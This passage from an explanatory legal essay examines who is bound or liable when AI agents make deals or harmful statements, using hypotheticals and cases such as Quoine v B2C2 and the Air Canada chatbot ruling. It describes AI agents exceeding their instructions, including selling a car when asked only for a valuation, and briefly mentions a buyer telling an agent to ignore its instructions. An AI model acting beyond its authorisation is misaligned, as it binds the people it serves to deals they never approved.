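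If Leo had neither kind of authority, Nora can still adopt the sale afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She can do so by saying yes or by banking Sam's deposit. Her week of silence could also count, if she knew what Leo had agreed and a reasonable person who objected would have spoken up. It would count for more if she knew that Sam was selling his old car in the meantime. But if she was in hospital and hadn't read her messages, her silence counts for very little, because ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts.

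Ratification makes the sale binding as if Leo had had authority on Monday. If Nora ratifies, she has to accept the whole deal, so she couldn't keep Sam's money and refuse to supply the new tyres Leo included. Sam can generally back out until she ratifies.

By the same reasoning, Habermolt users who never looked at their agents' opinions wouldn't have ratified them. Someone who sees a sale in their agent's log and closes the log without objecting has a weaker case for refusing the sale. This gives people a slightly perverse incentive not to look, although courts can hold a person to a deal if that person knew they lacked the facts and went ahead anyway.

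### Why the software is a tool

Traditional law would treat Nora's software differently from Leo. Agency is a relationship between persons in which one agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, says that a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and can't be a principal or an agent.

This affects who bears the loss. If Leo ignored his instructions, Nora could sue him for her losses. If the sale didn't bind her, Sam could sue Leo for claiming an authority he didn't have. Software has no legal duties or money, so either Nora or Sam has to accept the loss or try to recover it from a company.

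American statutes on electronic transactions settle part of the problem. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets software form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did or the terms it reached. The Act calls such software an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe it as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act provides only that a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. It doesn't specify when an action is attributable to that person.

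If the software is simply Nora's tool, her limit of $8,000 may protect her even less than it would have with Leo.

| What happened | If Leo made the deal | If the AI is Nora's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's advertisement told buyers to agree a price with her assistant | She is probably bound | She is probably bound |
| She asked only for a valuation, and the assistant found Sam and sold him the car | She isn't bound unless she ratifies | Unclear, but she may be bound because she set it running |
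| Sam knew the price was a mistake | She isn't bound | She probably isn't bound, under the rules on mistake |
| Nora saw the deal and banked the deposit | She is bound | She is bound |

The second row is the most troubling. Jack Luo's agent did something similar when it made him a dating profile, and a strict tool theory would presumably treat the profile's promise of a custom AI tool as his. The 1999 Act excuses some errors, but it protects individuals who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's software. If Sam had typed $65,000 by accident and the software had given him no chance to correct it, he might not be bound. Nora couldn't use that rule, because her own software made the mistake.

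Courts have rarely had to decide what happens when a language model agrees to a bad price, so lawyers look to older cases about simpler programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. Singapore's highest court upheld the trades. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, since the program could only follow his instructions. That test works badly for Nora's agent, because nobody decided in advance that it should accept $6,500.

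A model law that the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024 deals with surprises more directly. It normally attributes an automated system's actions to the person using the system. But the other side can't rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user couldn't reasonably have expected. Sam could probably keep a car he bought for a little less than it was worth, but probably not one he got for $65 or by telling the agent to ignore its instructions. This seems about right, although the model law binds nobody until a country enacts it.

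Some scholars still think agency law is useful here, even if software can't be an agent. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses it to identify familiar problems, such as agents that know more than the people they serve or have too much discretion. He doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on systems that act so quickly and opaquely. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs are in effect risky agents without intentions. They would judge the conduct of these programs by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible.

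Permission from the represented person also doesn't oblige anyone else to deal with their AI. In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued an early order in Amazon's favor in its case against Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

### Who answers for a harmful statement?

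Suppose Maria's clone falsely tells a client that a rival firm is about to go bankrupt, and the rival loses the contract. The rival could try to sue Maria, the company that runs the clone or the developer of the underlying language model.

A business is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its customer-facing chatbot. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger about fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing, as a defense, that it caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't decide whether the developer, modifier or user should pay.

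Claims against developers have had mixed results. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok made a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. But in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed the claim, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A warning on Maria's clone might protect her less, since her client believed what the clone said.

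Also in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI and Google proceed. Her son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot that played a fictional character. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether they were liable.

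From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability law that treats software as a product. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as property damage and data loss. It doesn't cover a damaged reputation or a lost contract, which are the most likely results of a clone's careless remark. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law but withdrew it in 2025.

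Developers can try to use their contracts to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that British law gives large developers far too much freedom to do this. The businesses often have fewer resources and are less able to find the risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

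The NO FAKES Act would set a different limit on suppliers' liability, at least for replicas. As introduced, it would make the supplier of a tool liable if the tool is mainly for making unauthorised replicas of particular people, or if the supplier markets it that way. It would protect suppliers of general tools that are merely capable of producing such replicas. This limit is sensible because a developer can't check whether every customer has permission to use a voice. But that wouldn't be a good reason to excuse a developer whose model regularly makes false claims that people went bankrupt.

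Who could best have prevented the remark about the rival depends on why the clone made it. If Maria put an unfounded rumour in its archive, she should answer for it. If she had forbidden the clone to discuss competitors and the company's filter failed, the company that runs the clone should answer. If the model made up the story without prompting from either, the developer bears more of the responsibility. The rival can't see which of these happened, so it would be fairer to let it claim from Maria, who chose to have a clone speak for her business, and to let her recover the money from whichever company was at fault. At present she may be unable to recover it, because she probably accepted terms of service that limit what either company owes her.
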